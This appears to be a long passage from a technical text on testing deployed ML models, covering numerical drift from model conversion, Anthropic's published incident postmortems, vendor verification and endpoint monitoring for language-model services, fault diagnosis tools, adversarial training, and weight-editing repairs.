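In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) measured how often converting a model changes its answers. He converted four image classifiers and one text classifier with the documented recipes of four converters, then compared every answer with that of the original PyTorch program. The image test used 7,854 photographs. None of the 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic changed any answers, but the 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 changed some.

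| Converter | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| ExecuTorch | 2.48% | −0.48 |
| ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 |

The ONNX Runtime version changed about 320 answers. It got 114 pictures wrong that the original had right, and 102 right that the original had wrong. In the other 104 or so, it replaced one wrong label with another. The total number of correct answers fell by only 12, so a team that checked accuracy alone would have approved this version.

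Measuring accuracy is enough to catch a badly broken conversion. TensorRT's 8-bit version of another classifier, EfficientNet-B0, changed 98% of the answers and lost 84 points of accuracy. The answers that changed for ResNet-50 were mostly near-ties, and those changes are easy to miss. In one typical case, the original gave "golden retriever" 14% and "cocker spaniel" 12%, and the LiteRT version gave "cocker spaniel" 16% and "golden retriever" 12%.

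The exact rates would probably differ on other pictures, since Rane mixed ten easy classes with ten that are hard to tell apart. He also ran the phone software on ordinary computer processors. Part of the effect comes from the calibration pictures, not the converter. Two ONNX Runtime versions of ResNet-50, calibrated on different sets of 256 pictures, disagreed on 3.44% of the test photographs.

Because changes are concentrated among near-ties, a small test set can find them. Before any conversion, Rane chose from a separate pool the 200 pictures on which the original network came closest to a tie. The LiteRT version of ResNet-50 changed the answers for 51 of these pictures, compared with 10 of 200 random pictures. Each of the 40 converted image classifiers that changed at least 0.5% of the answers in the full test also changed at least one answer on the near-ties. The 27 exact conversions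 changed none. Random pictures detected 38 of the 40, so the main benefit of near-ties is a clearer signal.

Rane did not attack the models, but his result matters for robustness tests. An attack pushes a picture towards a tie between two classes, where conversion most often changes the answer, so robust accuracy measured on the original weights may not hold for the 8-bit version. Rounding to 8 bits also hides the gradient, as in the rounded classifier from the section on checking attacks. A tester can build the altered pictures on the original network and then run them through the converted one, but this will miss some failures that only the converted network has.

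Small numerical differences matter more when a model acts many times in a row. *When Faster VLA Deployment Changes Closed-Loop Behavior* (2026) compared the PyTorch version of a robot-control model with a converted version. On one set of tasks, the PyTorch version succeeded 56.7% of the time and the converted version 33.0%. On another set, they were almost equal, at 73.3% and 74.0%. An earlier conversion produced outputs that pointed in nearly the same direction as the original's at each step (a similarity of about 0.98, where 1 means the same direction), but it failed every task. The comparison does not isolate the cause of the gap, but it shows that close agreement on single steps is weak evidence about performance on a whole task.

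### Anthropic's three faults in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is the most detailed public account of such failures in a large service. Anthropic runs its Claude AI models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. In early August 2025, users began to complain of worse answers. Anthropic eventually found three separate faults, all in the systems that run the models.

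| Fault | Began | Models affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Fix deployed from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Wrong tokens given high probability | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Change reversed on 2 September |
| Likely tokens lost during selection | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Change reversed from 4 September, model by model |

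The routing fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that accepts texts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic distributes requests sent more short ones to those servers, and the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so a few users got many bad answers while most got none.

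The second fault came from a misconfiguration on the TPU servers. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so the answer to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters, and code could contain obvious syntax errors.

The third fault began with an older one that Anthropic noticed in December 2024. Its TPU program sometimes dropped the most probable token even when the settings meant that token should always be selected. The models computed probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, which translates the program for the chip, could move some operations to 32 bits for speed. As a result, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable.

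In a simplified example, one step works at 32 bits and finds that the highest probability is 0.4010. The next step keeps only tokens that reach this value, but it works at 16 bits, where the same probability rounds to 0.4004. It therefore discards the most probable token.

Anthropic first added a workaround for the problem. In August 2025 it rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and deleted the workaround, which had also been hiding a second bug. The program used an approximate search to find the most probable tokens quickly, and this search returned completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor. Anthropic replaced the approximate search with an exact one and moved more of the calculation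 to 32 bits, which made the program slightly slower.

### Why the usual evaluations missed them

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had released changes to small groups of users first. It says these evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. It also relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. The small size of the faults helps explain why the evaluations missed them. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a benchmark score can fall by at most 0.8 points, even if all those answers are wrong. A model that gets 80% of 1,000 questions right has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so the drop would not stand out.

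The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's routine traffic change.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working implementation from a broken one, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its production systems. A check on a separate test server can't find a routing fault. Anthropic also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The account is Anthropic's own, and it gives the share of requests affected but not how much worse the answers were.

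### Faults in the product around the model

In April 2026 Anthropic investigated another month of complaints, this time about Claude Code and two related products. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the API, the service through which developers call the models directly, was not affected. The causes were three changes to the products:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium to shorten long waits. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
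- On 26 March it released a change meant to delete old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug made the program delete it again on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short. Removing such instructions one at a time later showed a 3% drop in one evaluation, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

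Only the second change was a coding mistake, and it had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests and tests of the whole product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing because the evaluations were too narrow to show its effect.

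A tester who sent fixed questions to the API throughout March and April would have found nothing wrong, so the test has to run on the product that people use. Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to the built-in instructions.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

When a company publishes a model's weights, other companies can sell access to the model, and each may run it differently. Moonshot found widespread differences between its own service and those of other providers, so in April 2026 it released the Kimi Vendor Verifier, a set of six checks for anyone who runs its models.

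| Check | What it does | Fault it is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Sends requests with permitted and forbidden settings | Wrong temperature, top-p and similar settings |
| OCRBench | Tests reading text in pictures, in about five minutes | A broken image pipeline |
| MMMU Pro | Asks questions about varied pictures | Wrong preparation of pictures |
| AIME 2025 | Sets competition mathematics with very long answers | Errors in stored intermediate results, and damage from quantisation |
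| K2VV ToolCall | Checks when the model calls tools and whether the calls are valid | Faulty templates and parsers |
| SWE-Bench | Sets complete programming tasks | Faults that appear only over many steps |

Every pre-verification test has to pass before the other tests start. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a version of this check for another testing tool, explains that the service must refuse a wrong setting. If the service accepts one without an error, users may get worse answers and blame the model.

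The long mathematics answers are useful because small errors accumulate over thousands of tokens, and a short benchmark would miss them. For tool calls, the verifier compares the service's decisions to call a tool with those of the official service. Its F1 score combines the share of the service's calls that the official service also made with the share of the official calls that the service reproduced. In the vLLM repair described above, these shares were 82% and 85%, which gives an F1 of 84%. But only 76% of the calls were valid, so a tester needs both F1 and the share of valid calls. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* gives 73% as a rough minimum for F1.

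The full set took Kimi about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each, or 240 processor-hours. That is reasonable before a release but too slow for hourly monitoring. Moonshot left the programming test out of the published code because the test needs a separate protected environment.

### Comparing with a reference on fixed inputs

The most informative test of a classifier runs the same pictures through the original program and the deployed one, then compares the numbers that enter the network, the class scores, and the labels, in that order. If the numbers entering the network differ, the fault is in decoding or resizing. With a language model, the tester can compare the exact sequence of tokens that enters the model, which would have exposed vLLM's missing marker immediately.

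Some differences are harmless rounding, so the tester first has to measure how much the reference's own answers vary. Rane ran the original twice and also changed the batch size, and no answer changed. On a server that processes requests in varying batches, answers naturally vary more, and the test needs a tolerance to match. The inputs should include near-ties and several batch sizes, because Anthropic's search bug appeared only at some batch sizes. The test should also cover the code that runs after the network. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) found more disagreement in models that locate objects in pictures, mainly because converted versions broke ties or ordered results differently, or because the target program only partly supported some operations.

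Once answers have changed, the team may want to know whether the new version is worse. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) use only the inputs that one version gets right and the other gets wrong, as in the earlier comparison of two ImageNet classifiers. Let b be the number that only the original gets right and c the number that only the new version does. If neither version is better, each of these b + c cases is like a fair coin toss, and the test computes the probability of getting b or more heads.

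Rane's ONNX Runtime result has b = 114 and c = 102. A fair coin gives at least 114 heads in 216 tosses about 23% of the time, so there is no good evidence that this version is worse, although it changed 320 answers. If b were 130 and c were 86, the chance would be about 0.2% and the team should reject the version, even though accuracy would drop by only 0.56 points. Kübler and colleagues could detect real drops as small as 0.3%.

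A team's promises determine whether it should worry about all changed answers or only worse ones. If it measured robustness for each picture on the original weights, every changed answer weakens that evidence, even if the average is the same.

### When the outputs are random

Two correct copies of a language model will usually write different texts if the program chooses tokens at random. The tester then has to compare two collections of answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each question from the reference and from the service, and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Their measure is

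difference = average match within reference + average match within service − 2 × average match between them

Suppose a question has a one-word answer. The reference gives "red" three times and "blue" once, and the service gives "red" once and "blue" three times. Within each group, three of the six pairs match, so both averages are 0.5. Between the groups, 6 of the 16 pairs match, so the average is 0.375. The difference is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

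To see whether 0.25 is large, the tester divides the eight answers into two groups of four in every possible way. Of the 70 divisions, 34 give a difference of at least 0.25, so chance would produce a difference this large almost half the time. If the reference had given only "red" and the service only "blue", just 2 of the 70 divisions, or about 3%, would have given a difference as large. With four answers per group, the tester can therefore detect only very large differences.

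With an average of ten answers to each of 25 questions, the test typically detected a quantised or otherwise altered model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. The test was poor at telling 16-bit from 32-bit versions. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected quantisation in smaller models less than 20% of the time. It also found large differences between copies of the same model at a reputable provider, so a failure does not prove a company has substituted a cheaper model.

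Testers who can run the reference themselves can use stronger tests. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that draws one answer from the service and about 100 from the reference, then checks how the service's tokens rank among the reference's probabilities. If the service is faithful, all ranks should be equally common. A tester who controls both programs can also give them the same random numbers, and they should then choose the same tokens except for differences caused by rounding. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) describes a similar audit for outside services that needs probabilities only from the reference.

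### Checking after release

A service can change after it has passed every test. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, built a monitor that sends a service 800 very short requests every few hours, always with the same questions. It compares each new set of answers with the first set, using the same idea of mixing and dividing the answers, and adds up the evidence over time. When the evidence passes a limit, the monitor records a change and starts again from the newest answers.

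In controlled trials, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, a different inference program and 8-bit quantisation at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025 it recorded no changes in Moonshot's own service for one Kimi model, while nearly every check of another provider, DeepInfra, showed a change. A month later it flagged a third provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

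Such a monitor would probably have missed the start of Anthropic's routing fault. At 0.8%, only about six of the 800 requests would have reached the wrong servers. At 16%, about 128 would have, which is much easier to detect. To catch rare faults, a team also needs to record which server and program version handled each request, so that it can compare groups of requests. User complaints are also useful, since they were the first sign in both of Anthropic's incidents.

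### Which part of the system produced the result

In many deployed systems, several components can produce the same good result, and testers easily credit the wrong one. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, studied systems with a safety filter in front of a model. The filter can block a harmful request, and the model can refuse it because of its own training. Published safety scores usually count both as the filter's results.

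The two are easy to separate. When the filter blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and the model never receives the request. Zhang and colleagues counted these messages and then counted the model's own refusals among the remaining answers. With the same filter, models and test requests, the filter's share of the refusals was

- 0% when the request came through a channel that the filter does not read;
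- 41% to 45% when the filter read what the user had sent;
- 99% when the evaluators gave the filter a clearer version of the request than it would get in real use.

In another comparison, two systems refused similar numbers of harmful requests, 100 and 91 out of 100, but one system's filter had blocked 99 of them and the other's had blocked none. A team relying on the filter that blocked none could lose most of its protection if it later switched to a less cautious model, although no test of the complete system had shown a problem.

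The share describes where the refusals came from, not how much harm the filter prevented, because the model might have refused many of the blocked requests anyway. To measure what the filter adds, a tester has to run the same requests with and without it. Robustness tests need the same comparison. If a system compresses each picture before an adversarially trained network classifies it, the tester should attack both the network alone and the whole system before attributing any of the robust accuracy to the compression.

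## Finding the cause of a failure and repairing it

A team wants its CIFAR-10 classifier to reach 45% robust accuracy at 8/255, but it scores 21% under AutoAttack. The cause could be bad labels, a bug in the training code, an unsuitable training objective or a faulty test. To find out which, the team can replace parts of its own work with parts that have a published score and see which replacement gives the expected result.

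### Comparing with published results

The test is the easiest part to check. The team downloads a published *checkpoint* (a file of trained weights) of a robust network and runs it through its own attack script, with the same picture loader, pixel range and epsilon. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) used six such checkpoints from RobustBench. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the ordinarily trained one has 0% accuracy and an adversarially trained one called Engstrom has 49.25%. If the team's script gives about 49% for Engstrom, it probably works. A score of 20% would suggest that the script damages the pictures or exceeds epsilon, and 70% would suggest a weak attack. The team can also test the ordinary checkpoint, since an attack that leaves it with more than a few per cent accuracy is too weak.

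A test that passes both controls can still be wrong, because an attack that works on the published models may miss adversarial examples for the team's own. Ghamizi and colleagues continued training the ordinary network on adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy was then 85.0% under PGD, 68.9% under the one-step attack and 36.6% under AutoAttack. A one-step attack that lowers accuracy more than PGD does is a sign of gradient masking. A team that relied on PGD would have overestimated this network's robust accuracy by almost 50 points.

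The next comparison checks the training code. The team uses its own program to train a network by a published recipe, with the same architecture, data, epsilon and number of attack steps. If the score falls clearly short of the published one, the fault is probably in the program or the library, and the team can return to checks such as the pixel-range test. If the scores match, the team has ruled out faults only in the code that the recipe uses.

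When both comparisons come out right, the cause is a difference between the recipe and the team's version. The team should first train the plain recipe with several random seeds to measure how much the score varies by chance, because otherwise it can't interpret a drop of one point. It then adds its own components to the recipe one at a time.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. The published recipe reaches 44%. The team's version uses 20,000 extra pictures and a wider network, and it ends with ten passes of ordinary training meant to recover clean accuracy.

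| Run | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Published robust checkpoint (published score 49%) | 48% |
| Published ordinary checkpoint (published score 0%) | 0% |
| Published recipe, team's code, three seeds | 43%, 44%, 45% |
| Recipe with the extra pictures | 44% |
| Recipe with the wider network | 46% |
| Recipe with the ten ordinary passes | 20% |
| Team's full version | 21% |
| Full version without the ten ordinary passes | 47% |

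The test and the training code both pass their checks. The extra pictures make no difference, the wider network helps slightly, and the ordinary passes remove more than half of the robust accuracy. Because two components can be harmless separately but harmful together, the last run removes one component from the failing version. This restores the score, so the team has found the cause. The code implemented the objective as the team specified it, so the fault is in the objective.

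If the recipe had scored 3%, the team would have looked for a bug in the routine that alters the training pictures. If the extra pictures had lowered the score, the team would have checked their labels and resizing. The procedure takes a lot of compute because the example needs seven adversarial training runs besides the original one. A team can reduce the compute by using a small network first.

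Ghamizi and colleagues observed the effect in the example when they trained the Engstrom checkpoint for 40 more passes with the ordinary loss. Its clean accuracy rose from 87.0% to 93.5%, but its robust accuracy fell from 49.3% to 30.7%. The robust accuracy of another checkpoint fell from 59.5% to 6.6%. Four of the five robust networks became less robust, so anyone who adapts a downloaded robust model to new images should keep the adversarial objective.

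### Tools that locate faults

Several research tools are designed to identify faults in training programs automatically. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025), in *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, compared four of them with the language model GPT-4 on 22 faults, of which 13 were planted and nine were real faults from Stack Overflow. The real faults came from a collection of 58, and the other 49 were excluded because they did not match their source or could not be reproduced.

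*Recall* is the share of a program's faults that a tool finds, and *precision* is the share of the tool's reports that are correct. If a program has three faults and a tool reports four, two of them correctly, the tool's recall is 0.67 and its precision is 0.5.

| Tool | Method | Recall | Precision | Recall with alternative fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | Trains the program 20 times and classifies the records | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
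| NeuraLint | Applies 23 rules without running the program | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | Applies ten rules to the program and its training run | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | Watches training for known symptoms | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | Reads the code | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The last column accounts for a poor network having several valid repairs. Kim and colleagues changed one setting at a time, trained every candidate ten times, and kept those that did at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives for the planted faults and 28 for the real ones. They scored each tool against whichever accepted fix was closest to its answer. This is fairer to the tools but also makes a lucky guess more likely to count.

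GPT-4 took about 15 seconds per program and was clearly the best, although more than half of its suggestions were wrong. Its recall on the real faults alone was 0.62. It may have seen some of the answers in training, since Stack Overflow posts are public. Current language models are much stronger and would probably do better.

GPT-4 improved 28 of 30 faulty programs. Random search, with 20 times the original training time, improved 17, and AutoTrainer, a dedicated repair tool that can handle only 21 of the programs, improved 10. But GPT-4 seems to have replaced the settings with good standard ones without finding the fault. Its repairs for seven different faults in one news classifier all led to the same accuracy, 81%. Only 18% of the kinds of change in its repairs of planted faults matched the known fixes, and in a preliminary trial, pointing out the faulty settings hardly changed its answers.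 Replacing the settings this way works well if the team only wants a better model, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

Other tools learn to recognise faults from records of training runs. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) presents DEFault, which detected about 94% of 52 real faulty programs and identified the root cause for about 63%. One example program rated car crashes as minor, moderate or severe from photographs, with an accuracy of only 32%. It had the wrong number of output neurons, the wrong activation function and the wrong loss function. Two earlier tools found nothing, another attributed the failure to missing activation functions, and DeepFD missed the wrong loss function.

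*Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (Jahan, 2026) tested how well fault-diagnosis tools work on programs that were not in their training data. It used 5,542 training records from 38 programs with planted faults. Researchers usually split the records at random, so runs of the same program end up in both the training and the test data. With that split, a simple classifier reached an accuracy of 0.469 on four types of fault. When Jahan kept all runs of a program on one side of the split, accuracy fell to 0.279, little better than the 0.25 expected from guessing. The accuracy of DEFault and DeepFD, with their original classifiers, fell from above 0.65 to 0.32.

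Further tests suggest that the classifiers had learned to recognise the programs. Given the same records, a classifier identified which of the 38 programs had produced a run with 62% accuracy, compared with 2.6% for guessing. When Jahan shuffled the fault labels within each program, accuracy on six fault types fell only from 0.47 to 0.41. A classifier that recognises a program can guess its most common faults without detecting any. The planted faults may differ from real ones, but a team with a new program should not expect the higher scores.

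One symptom, a loss above a million, did carry over to new programs. In 211 of the 219 runs with such a loss, it appeared during the first pass through the data, so a team can usually catch this failure before spending much computing time.

All these tools look for faults that lower clean accuracy or disrupt training. They have little to detect when a fault, such as the wrong pixel range, leaves clean accuracy high and training smooth, so diagnosing a robustness problem still requires the comparisons above.

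### Repairing code and data

Fixing the training code does not change the weights that the faulty code already produced, so the team has to retrain the network. The team should also keep the unit test that exposed the bug. If the data is faulty, the team has to correct it and retrain. A fault in the inference code takes less work to repair, because the team can correct the program and keep the weights. After any retraining, the team has to run the whole robustness test again.

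### Adversarial training

When the objective is at fault, the standard repair is adversarial training. Its usual form comes from Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who proposed looking for the weights that make the adversarial loss as small as possible:

min over w of (1/N) × Σ max over δ in Δ of loss(f(xᵢ + δ; w), yᵢ)

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the program uses PGD to approximate it:

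```
repeat for every batch of pictures:
    for each picture x with label y:
        x′ = PGD(start at a random point within ε of x)
    g = gradient of the average loss on the altered pictures,
        with respect to the weights w
    w = w − step size × g
```

The program has to repeat the attack for every batch, because each adjustment changes which alterations fool the network.

The truck classifier, which relies on a difference of about eight grey levels between the two halves of the pixel values, shows what this objective changes. An attacker with a limit of eight levels can change that difference by 16. Under attack, the score is therefore

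0.01 × 1,536 × (difference − 16/255)

and it stays positive only if the difference exceeds 16 levels. Adversarial training pushes the model away from the eight-level difference and towards larger ones, if the pictures contain any.

The quality of the inner search matters. Networks trained with the one-step attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* turned out to be weak against PGD, as *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) recounts. Madry and colleagues argued that a network trained against PGD would also withstand any other gradient-based attack. Later results largely support this within the perturbation set used in training. By late 2018 the best attacks had lowered the robust accuracy of Madry's CIFAR-10 network to 44.71%, according to *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018), and AutoAttack later lowered it by less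 than another point. Protection against other kinds of perturbation is much weaker. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites several studies in which PGD-trained networks resisted mainly the kind of attack used in training.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training takes more computation as the number of PGD steps grows. At ten steps per picture, a one-day training run takes about eleven days. Researchers are still working on versions that need less computation because they use one-step attacks, including *SORA* (2026). Larger networks benefit more from adversarial training, but using them adds further computation.

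Clean accuracy also falls. The eight-level difference is a real clue, so the truck classifier becomes less accurate on unaltered pictures if it stops using that difference and has nothing as good to replace it. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) describes a proof by Tsipras and colleagues that accuracy and robustness conflict in this way for some kinds of data. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary ones of similar design and found that the loss depends heavily on the task, averaging 3.50 points on CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5 and 17.47 points on CIFAR-100 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Only two robust models across four benchmarks had higher clean accuracy than their ordinary counterparts, both by about 0.4 points.

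A team can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. TRADES, the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier, minimises

loss(f(x; w), y) + β × max over δ in Δ of KL(f(x; w), f(x + δ; w))

Here f stands for the network's class probabilities, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, with zero meaning they are equal. The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered pictures, and the second penalises answers that change under attack. A larger β favours robustness, and *SORA* uses the usually recommended value of 6 for CIFAR-10.

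Another option is to train on a mix of unaltered pictures and pictures altered at several values of epsilon. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports the effect of doubling the weight on unaltered pictures. In a small residual network, clean accuracy rose from 92.08% to 92.77% and robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. In a larger one, clean accuracy rose from 94.19% to 94.56%, but robust accuracy fell from 48.27% to 46.63%. The best mixture therefore depends on the network, and a team has to find it by trial.

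### Retraining on the failures that a test found

A team can also add the failures it has found to its training set and train again, but this may not fix other failures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of finding failures on four datasets. One used gradient methods, PGD and the one-step attack. The other used DeepHunter, which changes pictures at random, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and is guided by coverage measures such as neuron coverage.

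The gradient methods found more failures than DeepHunter, but adversarial training with them did not repair the failures DeepHunter found. The retrained networks did worse than the originals on DeepHunter's pictures (p = 0.024). Retraining on DeepHunter's pictures also did not repair the failures the gradient methods found. Both kinds of retraining lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures (p = 0.002).

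An earlier study attributed adversarial training's weak protection against DeepHunter's inputs to changes such as rotation, which a gradient attack can't make. Yang and colleagues tested this by limiting DeepHunter to added noise and changes in contrast, brightness and single pixel values. Adversarial training protected the networks no better against these. They concluded that DeepHunter and gradient attacks find different defects. The size of the changes may be a simpler explanation, since a change in brightness can shift every pixel by far more than the epsilon used in training, which was 16/255 for CIFAR-10.

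Adversarial training can still help with ordinary distortions. When Ghamizi and colleagues continued an ordinary network's training on adversarial examples, its accuracy on pictures with common corruptions rose from 57.5% to 71.0%. Their study used different distortions and different training from the previous one. A team that needs robustness to both rotation and small pixel changes should train on both and test each separately.

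### Editing the weights

Retraining changes nearly every weight to correct a few answers, so some researchers try to change only the weights responsible for the errors. *PRUNE* (2025) describes several approaches. Arachne searches for better values of selected weights, and NNrepair locates suspicious weights and calculates new values with a constraint solver. REASSURE instead keeps the original weights and adds a small patch network for the region around the faulty input.

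The two-input classifier from the section on attacks shows why an edit can cause new failures. It computes 3a − 2b − 0.25, and the altered truck at a = 0.4, b = 0.6 scores −0.25, which means "ship". Raising the constant by 0.3 gives that truck a score of 0.05 and corrects the answer. But every other score also rises by 0.3. A ship at a = 0.3, b = 0.4 goes from −0.15 to 0.15, so the classifier now misclassifies it as a truck.

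In late 2026, several groups tested whether language models can make such edits by reading the weights. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) got the best result, in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*. They trained small networks to check radiotherapy requests against four rules and planted flaws through the training data. Given only the rules and the weights, Claude Opus 5.5 identified the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks and repaired all 16, changing a median of three weights in each. Fourteen of the repairs broke no correct decisions. Retraining on correctly labelled requests repaired every network, but it changed nearly every weight and broke some correct decisions.

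Some edits used such large weights that the networks failed in 16-bit arithmetic, so a team would have to test an edited network in the number format it will use. Claude also recognised only two of the five sound networks without being pressed for an answer. Testing the networks against the rules was enough to detect every flaw.

Other attempts went worse. In *Computation, not weight access* (2026), a language model had to remove a planted error from a network that predicts patients' risk. When told which group of patients was affected, the model reduced the error from 1.61 to between 0.20 and 0.37 on the network's scale, and shifted other patients' scores by 0.07 to 0.09. A short script made a similar repair slightly better, in 0.2 seconds. In *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (2026), models repaired at most 4 of 18 game-playing networks with either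 wording of the task, and two of their edits made the network worse.

*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (2026) describes a robustness failure in which adding a single photon to the input reduced a network's success at recognising one kind of particle from 80% to 54%. Editing the weights restored it to 78–79%, as did further training, but the quality of the edits and their effect on the network's other outputs varied from run to run. These results are promising for small networks with a single known flaw. None of these studies attempted a repair on the scale of an image classifier, which has millions of weights and can be made to misclassify nearly any picture by a small change to it.

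### Is it useful to find more failures?

Ghamizi and colleagues argue that a test method for neural networks should be judged by how much it improves the model. Once a program has found one adversarial example, it can produce thousands more by making tiny changes to it, so the number found is a poor measure of the method. They reviewed 30 influential papers on testing, and 21 never used their tests to improve a model.

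Another experiment tested whether carefully chosen tests make better training data. The ordinary network was trained for 40 more passes on adversarial examples, either from the usual training pictures or with part of the set replaced by pictures selected by a test measure.

| Training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual set | 86.5% | 36.6% |
| Selected by neuron coverage | 75.1% | 23.8% |
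| Selected by DeepGini | 68.2% | 20.1% |
| Selected by surprise (likelihood) | 65.5% | 7.0% |

Selection made the repair worse on this network. On two of the five networks that were already robust, one of the measures beat the usual set by less than two points, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 test pictures.

Collecting failures in advance also worked poorly. A network trained with the ordinary loss on a set that was half PGD examples reached only 3.1% robust accuracy, compared with 36.6% when the program attacked the current weights throughout training. Old failures become outdated as the weights change, while adversarial training produces new ones at every step. A team that already uses adversarial training gains little from another 10,000 failures of the same kind.

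Finding a new kind of failure is much more useful than finding more failures of a known kind. If a classifier withstands small pixel changes but fails in fog, the team learns that it needs foggy pictures or a wider perturbation set. No amount of PGD at 8/255 would have shown this. Even a few failures can help locate a cause, for example if they all come from one camera.

Failures are also useful for checking a repair, but only if the team keeps them out of training. Ghamizi and colleagues retrained one robust network on pictures selected by neuron coverage. Its robust accuracy was 62.7% on the pictures that had supplied the training examples and 50.4% on separate pictures. A team should therefore divide its original pictures into two groups before it generates any failures, and use one group for repairs and the other only for measurement.
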